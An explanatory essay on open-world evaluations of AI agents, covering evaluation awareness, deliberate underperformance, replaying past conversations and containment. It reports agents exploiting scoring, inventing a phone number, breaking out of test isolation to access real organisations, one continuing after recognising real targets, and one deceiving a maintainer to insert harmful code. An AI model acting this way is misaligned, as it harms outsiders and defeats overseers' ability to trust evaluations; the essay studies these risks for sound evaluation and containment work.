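With so few runs, open-world evaluations can't rank models either. If one agent publishes its app and another fails, the second might have succeeded in another run. Kapoor and colleagues reply that these tests are for finding out what an agent can do, and that comparisons should be left to benchmarks. When there is enough money, they suggest also reporting the success rate for a given budget, or the chance of at least one success in many attempts. At $1,000 a run, 20 runs of the app experiment would cost as much as the compiler and would still leave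 a margin of error of about 22 percentage points around a 50% success rate.

Human help raises a different problem. People step in so that an incidental obstacle doesn't hide an agent's ability, but the more they help, the less the result shows what the agent can do alone. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to record when, why and how anyone intervened. They also admit that blaming the crash in their own experiment on the infrastructure was a judgement call. In another project they review, researchers asked agents to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. The agents failed on their own and produced solutions that exploited the scoring. One later succeeded with human guidance, so reporting only the final result would have been badly misleading.

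Of the objections to testing in the real world, the one with the weakest reply is that the internet changes. An agent may complete a task because it is competent or because it found a solution online, and there will be more solutions to find next year. Kapoor and colleagues reply that some benchmarks need the internet too, and that closing it off makes a test less realistic. Both points are true, but neither makes this year's result comparable with last year's. Logs can show whether an agent copied something during the run, but not whether it had learned the solution in training.

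A long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers can't read the full logs and may miss important events. They also need to know the field well enough to judge the work. The people who run an open-world evaluation are often the only ones who write about it, and in Anthropic's case, the company was also testing its own product.

### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. Leading models increasingly notice signs of a test and sometimes change their behaviour, according to work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research (a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI) cited by Kapoor and colleagues. A realistic setting removes some of those signs, but an agent can still suspect a test if an account is only a week old or a task is oddly convenient.

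In the app experiment, the researchers told the agent that it was being evaluated. They expected concealment to become harder with each generation of models, and since they publish their plans, a future agent might come across a description of its own test. Telling the agent also let them explain that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely ask a person to handle certain obstacles, such as a website's check that the user is human.

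Their main argument is that awareness of being tested threatens tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. If evaluators test whether an agent lies to customers, an agent that is honest only when it recognises a test will pass, and the result will be wrong. But an agent that gets an app into the store has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

That reasoning works for successes. It fails for failures if a system could underperform on purpose. Let a be the success rate when the system does its best, and u the share of runs in which it deliberately fails. The evaluators then observe

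observed success rate = a × (1 − u)

If a model can do 80% of the tasks but deliberately fails 75% of those, evaluators would see a success rate of 20%. If they can't rule out deliberate failure, that result is compatible with any true ability from 20% to 100%. Running the test more often would measure the 20% more precisely, but would not reveal how often the model fails on purpose.

Deliberate underperformance would do the most damage in tests where failure is the reassuring result. If a model failed a test of whether it could attack a computer network, for example, its developer might rely on that result when deciding to release it. In the app experiment, success was the worrying result, and the agent succeeded. The argument therefore supports what Kapoor and colleagues did, but it can't support a claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability.

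Evaluators can look for indirect signs, such as a system failing easy steps after completing harder ones, or its results jumping when the instructions give it a reason to do well. Neither sign is conclusive, because uneven results are normal for current models and better instructions also help a system that was not deliberately underperforming.

An agent's awareness that it is being tested can also affect its behaviour during a test of ability. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have invented the phone number because they had told it that they would count its requests for help. The agent still invented the number, but this is weak evidence of how often it would make up information for an ordinary customer who had not told it that it was being judged.

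### Replaying past conversations

Evaluators can reuse real people's past conversations, which avoids many of the signs of a test without exposing the public to an untested model. Kapoor and colleagues cite work at OpenAI by Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025) on what they call production evaluations, where "production" is the software term for a live service. In the simplest form, an evaluator takes a recorded conversation, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement and grades it.

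The new model receives much the same text as it would in ordinary use, so it has few clues that it is being tested. The user's messages are real, including the three-word answers and missing details that simulated users reproduce badly. No user sees the new reply, so a harmful one hurts nobody.

The method is also cheap enough to find rare behaviour. Suppose that a model misleads users in one conversation out of 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, an evaluator needs n conversations, where

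1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.95

which gives n ≈ 30,000. A developer can easily generate and grade 30,000 single replies, whereas nobody could submit 30,000 apps to Apple as a test.

Replay becomes less realistic after the first new reply. If the new model asks a question that the old one didn't, the recording contains no answer, so the evaluator has to stop or use a simulated user. Agents are even harder to test this way because the files and bookings they would act on have changed since the recording. The evaluator has to simulate them, and mistakes in the simulation can show the agent that it is being tested.

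Replaying old conversations is better suited to studying everyday behaviour than to finding new abilities or the limits of what an agent can do, because people mostly ask a model for things they expect it to manage. The results are also hard for outsiders to check, since usually only the company that runs the service has the conversations, and users' privacy limits what it can share.

### Harm to people outside the test

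Unlike replay, testing an agent with access to live systems can harm people outside the test. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails in AI Village, a long-running public experiment with groups of agents. In 2026, several developers and the UK AI Security Institute reported much more serious incidents during tests of hacking ability.

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents got around restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that nobody had ordered the attack, and that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations its models might have affected. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed incidents, which they traced to test environments mistakenly connected to the internet.

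Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. In a similar OpenAI case, the name evaluators had invented for the target happened to match a real website. Irregular, a testing firm that several developers use, said its customers' disclosures all stemmed from one fault in a single scenario. A shared supplier can spread one mistake across tests that look independent.

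The UK institute's incident was different because the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the institute wanted the agents to be able to find and use tools as a real attacker would. It had also turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no lasting harm. Because the test conditions were deliberately permissive, 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

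In some of these incidents, the model mistook a real target for part of the test, which is the opposite of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access, so this was a reasonable assumption at first. When signs appeared that the targets were real, the models responded differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its actions would amount to a real attack, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped, and Anthropic thought that even this one had gone too far. The UK institute is still unsure what its agents had recognised, and when.

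This complicates the case for telling agents they are being tested. An agent that knows it is in an evaluation may treat everyone it meets as part of the evaluation. Very realistic simulations could make the confusion worse, since an agent used to convincing imitations has less reason to think the next website is real. Evaluators therefore can't rely on the agent to notice when it has left the test.

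### The cost of containment

The UK institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor runs as they happen, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its work. Irregular corrected its fault and notified the organisations affected.

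Governments have since published advice. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, giving it only limited and quickly revocable access, and practising an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying on instructions to the model or the model's own safeguards. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October. The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes beyond the limits of its task or human oversight, without anyone ordering it.

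Testing budgets should include containment because the features that make a test realistic also allow it to do damage. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about one in 47,000, if each incident involved a single run. The UK institute's rate was almost 4,000 times as high. The models, tasks and safeguards differed, so internet access can't explain the whole difference, but closed environments evidently prevent most such incidents. The remaining risk still isn't negligible when a developer runs a hundred thousand tests or more.

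Measuring reliability adds to the exposure. If each run has an 8% chance of affecting an outsider, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

1 − 0.92⁸ = 0.49

or about even. An evaluator with live internet access therefore can't treat extra runs as a matter of model fees alone. Somebody has to watch them, and a pause after an incident delays what the evaluators would have learned about newer models.

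Kapoor and colleagues argue that using the real setting can be more efficient than building an elaborate imitation. They are probably right if we count only the evaluator's time and money, since preparation took eight hours and $50, while a good copy of a complex program can cost $300,000. But this leaves out the time of people who did not agree to take part in a test. In this case they were Apple's reviewers, and in other tests they could be a maintainer who has to deal with harmful code or staff at a company that has to investigate a break-in.

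Requiring a person's approval before anything leaves the environment would preserve some of the realism while protecting outsiders. In the app experiment, the agent needed permission only to release the app to the public, and by then it had already given Apple the invented phone number. A check on every outgoing message would have caught this, but somebody would have had to be available throughout the run.
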